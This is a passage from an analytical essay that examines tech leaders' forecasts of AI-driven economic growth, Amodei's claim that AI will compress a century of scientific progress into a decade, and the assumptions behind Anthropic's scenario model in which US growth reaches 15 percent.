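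The robots' purchase price isn't the main obstacle. In July 2025, Musk imagined Tesla making a billion robots a year at around $30,000 each, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Predicts $30 Trillion From Tesla's Robots, Calls AI 'Supersonic Tsunami'* (2025). At that price, buying a billion robots over a decade would cost $3 trillion a year, less than 3 percent of world output. If each robot did the work of five average workers, it would pay for itself within months, and investors would readily fund it.

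Building them that fast is harder. If manufacturers made one million humanoids in the first year and doubled production every year, they would reach a total of a billion in year ten, when they would be making about 500 million a year. The world makes roughly 90 million cars and trucks a year. If manufacturers made only 100,000 robots in the first year, production would have to grow about 2.6-fold every year to reach a billion in the same time. Robots that build robots could help, but the mines, chip plants and motor factories that supply them would have to expand just as quickly. Fortune (2025) reported that the investment bank Morgan Stanley, which is optimistic about the technology, thought a billion humanoids might be in use by about 2050. When that report came out, Tesla had yet to deliver on its promises for its robot, Optimus, and the engineer who had led the project had left.

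Musk himself stresses that electricity is a limit. He warned the G20 of a shortfall of at least 15 gigawatts for AI chips in 2027. If each robot used an average of 500 watts, a billion robots would need 500 gigawatts, about a seventh of the world's electricity output, not counting the factories and data centers that support them. He also said available power outside China was growing 10 to 20 percent a year. Even if all the world's electricity grew that fast for ten years, supply would be 2.6 to 6.2 times as large. An economy ten times as large would then have to use 38 to 74 percent less electricity per unit of output than today's.

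People also have to want what the robots produce. Musk expects robots to satisfy human demand so fully that nobody can think of anything else to ask for. That would count against sustained triple-digit growth, because people who have all the robot-made goods they want would spend additional income on things robots can't multiply, such as land in a popular city or another person's attention. Moll and Imas say double-digit growth requires, among other conditions, that people keep spending heavily on whatever gets automated and that the output has buyers.

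Musk also expects prices to fall, because output would grow faster than the money supply. This weakens another of his claims, reported by Fortune in February, that only AI and robots can save the United States from bankruptcy. Debt is fixed in dollars, so if output doubled while prices halved, national income in dollars wouldn't change and the debt would be no easier to repay.

### Altman's claims about value and tasks

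In early 2025, Altman wrote that the socioeconomic value of advances in AI is super-exponential, according to eWeek. His claim describes how value rises with intelligence, not with time or money, so it doesn't translate easily into a forecast of economic growth.

Nadella has summarized Altman and others as saying that intelligence grows with the logarithm of computing power. Suppose, then, that each step up in intelligence takes ten times as much computing. If each step also made AI ten times as valuable, value would grow exponentially with intelligence but only in proportion to the computing used. "Super-exponential" means that the multiple gets larger with each step, so value would eventually grow faster than computing. This could justify very large investments in AI, but it isn't enough to predict how fast GDP grows, which also depends on how much of that value customers pay for and how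 large AI becomes relative to the rest of the economy.

In September 2025, Altman told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that he could easily imagine AI doing 30 to 40 percent of today's economic tasks "in the not very distant future", Fortune (2025) reported. He was describing a share of tasks rather than a growth rate. Suppose those tasks account for 35 percent of all costs and AI halves the cost of doing them. Total costs would fall by 17.5 percent, so the same resources could produce 21 percent more. Spread over ten years, that gain would add 1.9 percentage points a year to growth. If AI did the tasks at no cost, the gain would be 54 percent, or 4.4 points a year. Both figures assume that the people who used to do these tasks find equally productive work elsewhere.

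By March 2026, Altman was suggesting that GDP might plummet in a "forever deflationary world" where intelligence is too cheap to meter, according to Fortune (2026). Falling prices alone wouldn't lower real GDP, which is adjusted for price changes. If AI tutoring became 90 percent cheaper and students bought ten times as much, spending on it would be unchanged and real output would rise. Measured real output would fall only if free or nearly free services replaced paid ones. Altman and Musk both assume abundant machine intelligence but reach opposite conclusions about GDP.

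### Hassabis and the Industrial Revolution

Hassabis told the same G20 meeting that human-level AI would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, according to TechCentral.ie. He gave no growth rate, and the comparison doesn't imply one without a time period.

From 1820 to 1900, output per person in Western Europe and the United States rose 168 percent in total. Ten times that gain would make people about 18 times as rich, which requires growth of only 3.7 percent a year if it takes another 80 years, but 33 percent a year if it takes ten. Hassabis's claim could therefore fit either 4 percent growth or explosive growth.

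The comparison also depends on AI that Hassabis doesn't expect immediately. At Davos in January 2026, he stood by his estimate of a 50 percent chance that AI would have all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade, according to a World Economic Forum transcript. Amodei, on the same stage, expected it sooner. Hassabis thought coding and mathematics were easier to automate because a computer can check the results, whereas a prediction in chemistry or physics may need an experiment. He also thought AI still couldn't come up with new questions and theories. The faster science that he and Altman hope for would raise growth only after discoveries reached production, so the need for experiments could delay the economic gains too.

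### Nadella's test and other cautious leaders

In February 2025, Nadella proposed judging AI by economic growth instead of by whether a company says it has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level abilities in all areas. "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%," he told Patel in *Satya Nadella*. He called self-declared AGI milestones "nonsensical benchmark hacking". The following month he again argued for measuring AI's success by global growth, according to Madrona's *AI, Ambition, and a $3 Trillion Vision*.

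Nadella's figure of 10 percent world growth is a standard, not a forecast, so news stories that list him among believers in 10 percent growth are wrong. He reasons that people who compare AI to the Industrial Revolution should expect growth to match. He suggested 5 percent after inflation for rich countries. If the 10 percent is also adjusted for inflation, which he didn't make clear, the two figures are hard to reconcile. Rich countries produce roughly 60 percent of world output at market exchange rates, so if they grew 5 percent, the rest of the world would have to grow about 17.5 percent for the world to reach 10 percent.

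Patel asked why Microsoft was spending $80 billion on infrastructure and not $800 billion if Nadella really believed in 10 percent growth, which would add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy. Nadella answered that supply has to match demand, and that he watches revenue from customers' use of AI to judge how fast to build. He also expected companies to take time to reorganize their work around AI, as they had with email and spreadsheets. He predicted that too many data centers would be built and looked forward to leasing the excess cheaply. These plans suggest that he thinks 10 percent growth is possible but wouldn't risk the company on it.

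His test is a useful check on hype, but a very capable AI could fail it for years while firms learned to use the technology. Failure would show only that AI had not yet transformed the economy.

Other leaders have been more reserved still. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips behind the boom, shared a stage with Musk in November 2025, where Musk predicted that work would become optional and money irrelevant. Huang said only that "everybody's jobs will be different", Fortune (2025) reported. At the G20 meeting, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta spoke of hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions, of jobs in skilled trades. Those jobs are in building data centers, so they concern the investment boom, not AI's effect on productivity once the centers are built.

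### Researchers and outsiders

Some of the best-known figures come from people other than company leaders. In a 2026 post that Musk endorsed, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advised people to start "pricing in economic doublings" when they think about the 2030s. Moll and Imas read this as growth of 100 percent a year, but Douglas didn't say how often the economy would double. Two doublings in ten years require growth of 15 percent a year, and three require 23 percent, while Musk's claim of triple-digit growth would require a doubling every year.

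Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his essay *Situational Awareness* that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more in the decade ahead. The figure appears in a chapter on the step from human-level AI to superintelligence, so it depends on AI far beyond human ability. Aschenbrenner was not speaking for a company. By contrast, Jack Clark's figure of a $44 trillion US economy by 2030, reported in The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026), comes from Anthropic's own economic model.

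### The claims side by side

| Speaker | Figure | Economy | Date | Condition | Reasoning offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, Dec 2025 | Double-digit growth | United States, as the press read it | Dec 2026 to June 2027 | None | None |
| Musk, Dec 2025 | Triple-digit growth "possible" | United States, as the press read it | About 2030 | Applied intelligence is a proxy for growth | The proxy itself |
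| Musk, March 2026 | More than ten times larger, or 26 percent a year | Not named | 2036 | None | Abundant AI and robots |
| Musk, G20, Sept 2026 | 20–30 percent larger, a level | World | None | None | Higher productivity; "rough estimate" |
| Musk, G20, Sept 2026 | Ten times larger or more | World | About ten years for the robots | Over a billion robots, each worth five workers | Robots building robots |
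| Musk, Sept 18, 2026 | About 4 percent growth | United States | 2027 | None | None |
| Altman, Sept 2025 | 30–40 percent of today's tasks, not a growth rate | Not named | "Not very distant future" | More capable models | Rapid progress in AI |
| Altman, March 2026 | GDP might plummet | Not named | None | Intelligence too cheap to meter | Falling prices |
| Hassabis, Sept 2026 | Ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution | Not named | None | Human-level AI | Historical comparison |
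| Nadella, Feb 2025 | 10 percent, as a test; 5 percent for rich countries | World | None | None; not a forecast | A new industrial revolution should show up in growth |
| Huang, Nov 2025 | No growth figure | None | None | None | Jobs will be different |
| Douglas (researcher), 2026 | "Economic doublings" | Not named | 2030s | None | None |
| Aschenbrenner (outsider), 2024 | 30 percent a year and beyond | Not named | "The decade ahead" | Superintelligence | AI progress beyond human level |

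## Could AI fit decades of scientific progress into a few years?

Amodei's best reason for expecting AI to add more to output than AI companies earn is that it will speed up research. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicts that AI will fit the biological and medical progress that people would have made in the next 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10 years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". The 5 to 10 years begin when powerful AI arrives, which he thought in 2024 could happen as early as 2026. He expects the same of neuroscience but doesn't extend the claim to the whole economy, and he describes his predictions as educated guesses.

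### Marginal returns to intelligence

The marginal return to an input is what one more unit of it adds. Amodei gives the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. If it has 100 of each, one more pilot adds little. He thinks people should consider intelligence in the same way, by asking how much being smarter would help with a task and how soon.

The answer depends on what else the task requires, and he lists five limits. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Data may be missing. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that nobody can predict them far ahead. Laws, habits and ethical rules also slow work down, most obviously in clinical trials. The laws of physics also impose limits, such as on the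 number of transistors that fit on a chip.

Amodei therefore rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in days, but he also rejects the idea that it would add very little. He expects these limits to constrain AI heavily at first and less over time, because AI can find ways around some of them. It might, for example, develop cell experiments that replace slower ones on live animals.

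### From one major discovery a year to ten

Amodei bases the tenfold figure on his estimate that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are methods for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing, the gene-editing technique CRISPR and mRNA vaccines. He says nearly everything else in biology and medicine follows from them. If AI raised the rate to ten a year, a decade would produce roughly a century's worth of major discoveries.

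He gives several reasons to think more talent would raise the rate. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many discoveries could have come sooner. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Many began as small projects that few people believed in. Most also don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue them in parallel.

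He doesn't predict more than a tenfold speedup because some discoveries have to come in order, and experiments and equipment take time. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very skeptical of 100 years in one. He thinks the delays are roughly fixed, but that more work can be done at the same time.

These reasons are suggestive, but each has another explanation. Scientists who succeed once get better laboratories, more money and stronger students, which helps them succeed again. Researchers spent part of the 25 years before CRISPR editing on experiments that showed what the bacterial system does and how it cuts DNA, so not all of that time was wasted.

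Whether the speedup extends from major discoveries to all of biology matters even more. If major discoveries account for half of progress and only they speed up tenfold, total progress is 5.5 times as fast, provided the other half continues independently at its usual pace. If every discovery also needs that ordinary work before it is useful, total progress is only 1.8 times as fast. Amodei avoids this problem by assuming that AI will do everything a biologist does, including designing experiments and directing people or robots to run them. He says the most common misunderstanding of his argument is that he is describing AI as a tool for analyzing data.

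His predictions are sometimes more optimistic than his method supports. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling about 2 percent a year and thinks reductions of 95 percent or more are possible. At 2 percent a year, death rates would fall 87 percent in a century, and a 95 percent reduction would take almost 150 years.

### Altman and Hassabis on the pace of science

Altman has suggested an even larger speedup. In his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he wrote that AI might make it possible to do a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month. A decade in a year would match Amodei's tenfold rate, but a decade in a month would be 120 times today's pace, which Amodei would consider implausible for biology. Altman was referring to research on AI itself, and reasoned that AI can help invent better algorithms and computer hardware, which then produce better AI. He added that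 scientists already reported being two or three times as productive with AI.

Hassabis bases his argument on AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Finding one shape in a laboratory could take a doctoral student several years, and AlphaFold predicted about 200 million, so Hassabis likes to say that it did a billion years of doctoral work. He told CBS's *60 Minutes* in 2025 that AI might cut the time needed to design a drug from years to months or even weeks, and that an end to disease might be within reach in about a decade.

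AlphaFold is evidence that AI can almost eliminate a slow step in research. But it did not advance biology by a billion years, because scientists would never have studied most of the proteins whose shapes it predicted, and drug developers need to know more than a protein's shape. Once AlphaFold could predict shapes quickly, other steps limited how fast research moved.

### How much growth would a compressed century bring?

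An economy that grows 2 percent a year for a century becomes 7.2 times as large. If the same growth happened in ten years, the rate would be about 22 percent a year. But not all growth comes from new ideas. If research produces only the 1 percent a year that comes from total factor productivity (TFP), compressing a century of it into ten years gives TFP growth of about 10.5 percent a year.

| Speed of progress | Time for a century's progress | Annual growth if all 2 percent speeds up | Annual TFP growth if only 1 percent speeds up |
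|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50 years | 4.0 percent | 2.0 percent |
| 3.5 times | 29 years | 7.2 percent | 3.5 percent |
| 5 times | 20 years | 10.4 percent | 5.1 percent |
| 10 times | 10 years | 22 percent | 10.5 percent |
| 20 times | 5 years | 49 percent | 22 percent |

The two growth columns differ mainly because of investment. New ideas make it worthwhile to build new machines, and firms normally build them as the ideas arrive. The higher figure applies if firms could also build a century's worth of factories and equipment in ten years. The lower figure applies if the ideas arrive early but the equipment doesn't keep up.

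Both calculations apply the speedup to every industry, whereas Amodei's argument covers only biology, medicine and neuroscience. Health care is a little under a fifth of the US economy. If productivity there grew 10 percent a year instead of 1 percent and nothing else changed, national growth would rise by about 1.6 percentage points. Growth would still be below 4 percent, although GDP wouldn't include most of the value of such a large advance. Double-digit growth would also require a similar speedup in energy, construction, manufacturing and services.

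### Ideas have been getting harder to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth each researcher produces. They found that research effort had risen substantially while research productivity had fallen sharply. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Sustaining it took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, a fall in research productivity of about 7 percent a year, according to a passage quoted on the blog Conversable Economist (2020). They found that research productivity had fallen similarly for crop yields and new drugs. For the US economy as a whole, it halves every 13 years, according to the passage Warsh quotes in *The great productivity stagnation*.

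These findings partly support Amodei's case. If growth has depended on a constantly rising number of researchers, a technology that supplies millions more removes a serious constraint. Removing it matters even more as populations stop growing and countries run out of additional people to train.

If research effort has to double every 13 years just to keep growth steady, a century of steady growth takes roughly 3,800 times this year's effort, because the later years need much more than the early ones. Fitting that century into ten years would mean averaging about 380 times today's effort. Fitting fifty years of progress into ten would take an average of only about 25 times today's effort.

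Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI working at 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at ten times human speed would do the work of ten million people, roughly the number of researchers in the world today. Five million copies at 100 times human speed would do 50 times as much. So on numbers alone, his AI could plausibly deliver 50 years of progress in ten years, the low end of his range, but it would fall well short of a full century unless it was also much better at research than people are. If people would not have kept doubling their research effort, the next century would have brought less progress, which would be easier to compress but would also add less to growth.

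### What AI has done for research so far

AI has made the most progress in mathematics. In September 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem, which carries a $1 million reward. Theoretical physics has similar examples. The science writer Matt von Hippel challenged AI companies to do a very large calculation from his former field, and Claude did it within a month (*Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, 2026).

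A tenfold speedup would look modest if all research worked like this, but many other sciences need experiments, as Hassabis pointed out at Davos. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall gives the example of a predicted protein, which someone has to build and test in a living system.

AI research falls in between, because its experiments run on computers but still take time and money. Success in mathematics may not carry over fully to AI research, because its goals are more open-ended and feedback is slower.

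The broadest evidence on everyday science comes from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a project by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. (Imas is also Moll's co-author.) The researchers surveyed 637 American and British scientists and analyzed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average and putting most of that time back into research.

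Seven hours a week is a large saving for such a new technology. If scientists can now do 40 hours of work in 33, they can do 21 percent more in the same week. A tenfold speedup would require doing those 40 hours of work in four. Of the scientists who save time, 89 percent spend more than a tenth of the saving checking AI's output, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter, Codreanu told Hall. The scientists estimated their own savings, and frequent AI users may be overrepresented because the researchers recruited participants through online panels.

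Usage records show where AI probably saves researchers time. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) classified 207,049 research sessions from August and September. According to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary, gathering data takes up 28.6 percent of research time but accounted for about 12 percent of sessions, while writing takes up 16 percent of the time and accounted for 32 percent of sessions in the ordinary Claude app. Coming up with ideas made up 4.2 percent, although the 528 scientists Anthropic surveyed considered it the most important activity for discovery. In a test, the software that sorted the sessions chose the wrong task about three times in ten, but broader patterns held up among the classifications it was most confident about.

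OpenAI's data look much the same. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT.

The Anthropic researchers also estimate that scientists spend 63.4 percent of their time on work other than research, such as teaching and reviewing. If AI did all of that work, scientists would have 2.7 times as many hours for research, even if AI did no research itself. Taking over this work may be one of the easier ways for AI to speed up science.

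Expectations far exceed these measurements. Almost 98 percent of respondents to OpenAI's survey thought AI would bring an important discovery in their field sooner. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) points out that the survey had only 250 respondents and asked about a hypothetical discovery that would otherwise take ten years.

Faster individual work may not add up to faster science either. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that AI helps the scientists who use it but concentrates research on fewer subjects. A much-discussed 2024 study of AI's effect on scientific research, by Aidan Toner-Rodgers of MIT, should no longer count as evidence. MIT has since said it has no confidence in the data, according to an editor's note in Quanta Magazine's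 *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025).

### Are experiments the real constraint?

Critics of the compressed century argue that most sciences already have more ideas than they can test. If so, an AI that produces better hypotheses mainly adds to the backlog. Codreanu and colleagues' survey supports this. About 41 percent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection. Codreanu told Gamble (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026) that discovery is still limited by tasks AI may not yet be good at.

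A simple formula shows how much this can matter. If AI makes a share s of the work m times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole project becomes

1 / (s/m + 1 − s)

times as fast. In biology, chemistry and materials science, researchers spend about 40 percent of their time on physical work. If AI made the other 60 percent ten times as fast, a project would go 2.2 times as fast. If the other 60 percent took no time at all, it would go 2.5 times as fast. To reach ten times, the part that AI can't speed up must be no more than a tenth of the total.

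Anthropic's researchers reached a similar result with a more detailed model. If AI did every non-physical step and research budgets stayed constant, output would rise 15- to 16-fold in fields such as computing and statistics, but only three- to fourfold in laboratory sciences, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026). With today's AI and widespread adoption, output would roughly double in computing and rise by 41 percent in chemistry. The researchers present these figures as scenarios based on assumptions rather than forecasts.

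The estimate of a three- to fourfold speedup comes from Amodei's own company and is far below the tenfold speedup he expects for biology. A three- to fourfold speedup would bring 30 to 40 years of progress in ten years. If every industry sped up that much, TFP would grow 3 to 4 percent a year, based on the earlier calculation.

Amodei can reasonably answer that the model doesn't fully account for the quality of hypotheses, which is central to his argument. He expects smarter researchers to need fewer experiments. Suppose a laboratory tests ten drug candidates one after another, each test takes a year, and only the last one works. An AI that picked the right candidate first would save nine years without making any test faster. Whether AI can choose that well in biology is probably the most important open question about the compressed century.

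AI can also improve the experiments themselves. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) describes a way for AI agents to run microscopes, robotic arms and other instruments. The company says this cuts the time to connect equipment from weeks or months to hours or minutes, and then lets agents run experiments around the clock. Some laboratories already work this way, though Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, questions how far researchers can trust them.

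This would help most where people and equipment cause the delay. A laboratory that runs day and night can use its instruments for about four times as many hours as one that runs 40 hours a week. But it can't make a cell culture grow faster, and running ten animal studies in parallel takes ten times the animals and space of one. James Zou, a Stanford researcher who has built virtual AI laboratories, told Hall that real automated labs are so far mostly limited to some kinds of chemistry, that animal experiments are much harder to automate, and that such labs can be prohibitively expensive.

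In protein research, AI has sped up computer modeling but hasn't removed the need for laboratory testing. Anthropic reports in *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) that Claude sped up more than 30 models that scientists use to predict and design biological molecules, making them about four times as fast in just under four weeks. In the same announcement, Anthropic offered laboratory testing for more than 5,000 new protein designs, because a computer still can't establish which of them work.

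### From discovery to output

A discovery adds to GDP only when somebody produces and sells something using it. For a drug, that means trials, approval, a factory, and doctors who prescribe it. Faster discovery doesn't shorten those steps. If a drug takes three years to design and seven more to test and approve, designing it in a month cuts the total from ten years to about seven. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that much of speeding up drug development has more to do with policy and operations than with better science.

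Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and it takes a large study to detect such a small benefit. Very effective treatments move faster. Regulators approved the mRNA COVID vaccines in nine months, for example. If good drugs took about a year from start to finish, researchers could go through several rounds within his 5 to 10 years.

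Amodei is right that large benefits are easier to detect. If a treatment's effect is twice as big, a trial typically needs only a quarter as many patients. But the COVID vaccines also arrived quickly because governments paid for factories before the trials had finished, and because the virus was spreading so fast that researchers soon had enough infections to compare the groups. Researchers testing a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease have to wait much longer for people in the comparison group to become ill. Amodei recognizes this problem for aging, which happens over decades, and hopes for biological markers that show early whether a treatment is working.

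A delay doesn't necessarily reduce growth in the long run. If every discovery took exactly ten years to reach the market, a tenfold rise in discoveries would still produce a boom, ten years later. Growth is lower if the later stages can't handle so many discoveries at once. Only so many hospitals can run trials, and engineers can't build ten generations of power plants in the time it takes to build one. Firms also won't install a new machine if they expect a much better one within months. If a century's worth of discoveries arrived in ten years but took 30 years to spread through the economy, growth would average 6.8 percent a year instead of 22 percent. If we count only the 1 percent from TFP, growth would average 3.4 percent over those 30 years.

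Software and AI research face fewer of these obstacles, since a company can deliver a better algorithm to users the same day. The gap between discovery and output is widest in medicine, the field Amodei's claim was about.

### Research or ordinary work?

Some economists and AI researchers who expect AI to transform the economy doubt that science will be the main reason. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, for example, argue in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), published by the research group Epoch AI, that research and development contributes less to growth than Amodei, Altman and Hassabis suppose. They also think researchers' jobs require so many different skills that an AI with all of those skills could already do much of the economy's other work.

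The United States spends about 3.5 percent of GDP on research and development, far less than the share of national income that goes to workers, which is about 60 percent. If AI did all of today's research for free, the savings alone would make the economy less than 4 percent larger.

But the value of research goes far beyond what it costs, because everyone can keep using an idea once it exists. Codreanu and colleagues note that if AI works as an "invention of a method of invention", it could raise productivity growth for a long time. Suppose research became 3.5 times as fast and TFP growth rose from 1 to 3.5 percent. The economy would be 28 percent larger than otherwise after ten years and 64 percent larger after 20. By comparison, halving the cost of 35 percent of all tasks, as in the earlier calculation based on Altman's claim, would give a one-time 21 percent increase in output.

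On these assumptions, automation matters more than research at first but less in the long run. The research figures also leave out the time it takes to test and adopt discoveries, which could easily use up the first decade. Faster research likewise plays only a small role in Anthropic's own economic model. If double-digit growth arrived around 2030, as Amodei's dates imply, most of it would have to come from AI doing ordinary work.

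## What must be true for Anthropic's economic model to show 15 percent growth?

For growth to reach 15 percent in Anthropic's economic model, AI has to go from doing about 1 percent of people's work to 30 percent in three and a half years, and the US needs over 50 percent more capital than it would otherwise have. The model is mainly about AI doing ordinary office work. Korinek, Jones and colleagues present it in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by the Anthropic Institute in September 2026. They describe three possible paths for the US economy up to the start of 2030, and growth reaches 15 percent in only one. They call the paths scenarios rather than predictions and attach no probabilities to them.

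### Tasks, instances and the main inputs

The paper uses a task-based model, in which output comes from many tasks that either people or machines can do. A task is a type of work, such as reviewing contracts, and an instance is one performance of it, such as reviewing a particular contract. AI takes over tasks one instance at a time, so lawyers may review some contracts with AI and others without it.

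AI can help a worker do an instance of a task faster, which economists call augmentation, or do it without the worker, which they call automation. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, uses a nurse as an example. AI could help her draft discharge instructions and could order the ward's supplies by itself, but it can't bathe a patient.

In the model, AI affects only the tasks of the roughly 62 percent of workers in cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. AI can't do the work of the rest, including electricians and construction workers. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so cheap AI work can't easily replace other work, and the tasks that AI doesn't improve limit total output.

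| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work tasks AI affects (m) | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks' instances done with AI (d) | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI (m × d) | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Gain per instance, in logarithms (a) | 0.30–0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of AI use that is automation (ψ) | Same as 2030 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
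| New human tasks per automated task (ρ) | Same as 2030 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Elasticity of capital supply | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gain per instance is a natural logarithm, so a gain of 0.80 makes each instance e^0.8, or about 2.2, times as productive. The elasticity of capital supply is the percentage by which the capital stock grows when the price of renting capital rises 1 percent.

The 2026 values have some basis in data. The 14 percent comes from records of which tasks people use Claude for. The 10 percent is a judgment based on a Census Bureau survey, in which 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025. Korinek and colleagues chose a lower figure because firms that use AI use it for only a few tasks, and not every time they do them. The 2030 values are assumptions. In the extreme scenario, AI can do 80 percent of cognitive work and does about half of it.

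| Result at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average growth since mid-2026 | 2.0% | 2.3% | 4.1% | 10.1% |
| TFP compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital stock compared with no AI | – | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
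| Labor share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The average growth rates come from the paper's figures for the level of GDP. The modest result is slightly above the economist Daron Acemoglu's low estimate. Even the substantial scenario ends with growth faster than the 4.7 percent reached in 1999, the best year of the 1990s boom.

### Hulten's theorem

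Suppose a task accounts for 1 percent of all costs in the economy and becomes 20 percent cheaper. The economy can now produce the same output for about 0.2 percent less, so its productivity has risen about 0.2 percent. Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten, says that this works for the whole economy. To find the gain in total factor productivity (TFP), multiply each task's share of costs by its cost saving and add up the results. In this model that gives

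TFP gain ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a

The 0.6 is the labor share, meaning that wages are 60 percent of the economy's costs. It is needed because m counts only the work that people did before AI.

In the extreme scenario, AI affects half of people's tasks and does 60 percent of the instances of those tasks, so it does 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 percent of the work. Multiplying that by the gain of 0.8 and the labor share of 0.6 gives 0.144 log points, or a rise in TFP of about 15 percent. This result is the same whether AI helps workers or replaces them, because it depends only on the cost saving.

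The theorem is exact only for small changes. As AI makes some tasks much cheaper, those tasks make up a smaller share of total spending, so further savings on them matter less. The paper's exact formula accounts for this and gives a TFP gain of 13.4 percent, including a small contribution from faster research.

### From productivity to GDP

With the same labor and capital, GDP in the extreme scenario would therefore be about 13 percent higher than without AI. It is 32 percent higher because firms also build far more capital, in order to have machines do the work that people used to do. The paper's approximate equation for output per worker, in logarithms, is

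m·d·a + (1 − ρ)·ψ·m·d − (1 − σ)·ψ·m·d·a − σ·(0.4/0.6)·r

where σ is the elasticity of 0.5 between tasks and r is the rise in the price of renting capital. The table works out each part for the extreme scenario.

| Part of the equation | What it represents | Value |
|---|---|---|
| m·d·a | Cost savings, with capital growing in step with output | +0.240 |
| (1 − ρ)·ψ·m·d | Machines take over tasks and free workers for other work | +0.270 |
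| (1 − σ)·ψ·m·d·a | The tasks left to people are weak links | −0.108 |
| σ·(0.4/0.6)·r | Capital becomes more expensive as firms compete for it | −0.056 |
| Total | Output per worker | +0.346 |

A rise of 0.346 in logarithms is an increase of 41 percent, well above the 32.4 percent that Korinek and colleagues report. Their figure is lower because, in the scenario, many former office workers are unemployed in 2030 and others are still in cognitive jobs although they would produce more elsewhere. If every displaced worker could immediately take a job wherever one was needed, the exact equations would give about 43 percent, slightly more than the 41 percent approximation.

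In this equation, 15 percent growth depends more on how widely firms use AI than on how much better AI is at each task. If AI did only 40 percent of the instances it could do, as in the substantial scenario, and the other inputs kept their extreme-scenario values, the approximate gain would fall from 41 to 26 percent. If instead only the gain per instance changed, from 0.80 to 0.45, the approximate gain would fall to 33 percent. Wide use matters more because automation frees a worker for other work even when the machine is only a little cheaper.

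### Where would the capital come from?

Building the extra capital is probably the least plausible part of the extreme scenario. The model starts with capital worth about 3.5 times annual output. Without AI, GDP would be about $33.5 trillion at the start of 2030 and the capital stock about $117 trillion. The scenario requires 56 percent more capital, or an extra $66 trillion of data centers, power plants and other equipment. If firms built it at a steady pace from mid-2026, it would cost about $19 trillion a year on top of ordinary investment, roughly half of everything the United States produces. But most of it would have to be built in the last two years, when AI use grows fastest.

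Nothing in the model rules this out. It doesn't include people's decisions about how much to save, and the supply of capital rises 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the rental price. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that this is more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide. They chose the 3 percent figure because automated office work mostly needs computing equipment, which companies can finance on world markets and build in a year or two. Foreign investors could pay for some of the $66 trillion, but manufacturers would still have to make the equipment.

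The paper also tests a case where capital supply responds only a third as strongly, with an elasticity of 1. GDP in 2030 is then 21.3 percent higher than without AI, instead of 32.4 percent. If the final year's growth shrank in proportion, it would be about 11 percent. Even this scenario requires 33.5 percent more capital, or about $39 trillion. TFP grows 7.3 percent in the final year of the main extreme scenario, so without a huge investment boom, growth would probably stay below 10 percent.

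### Why growth reaches 15 percent in 2030

The 15.4 percent figure is growth over a single year, the 12 months to January 2030. The paper measures it as a change in logarithms, which equals an ordinary percentage increase of 16.6 percent. From mid-2026 to January 2030, GDP rises 40 percent, an average of 10.1 percent a year. Without the final year, the average is about 7.6 percent.

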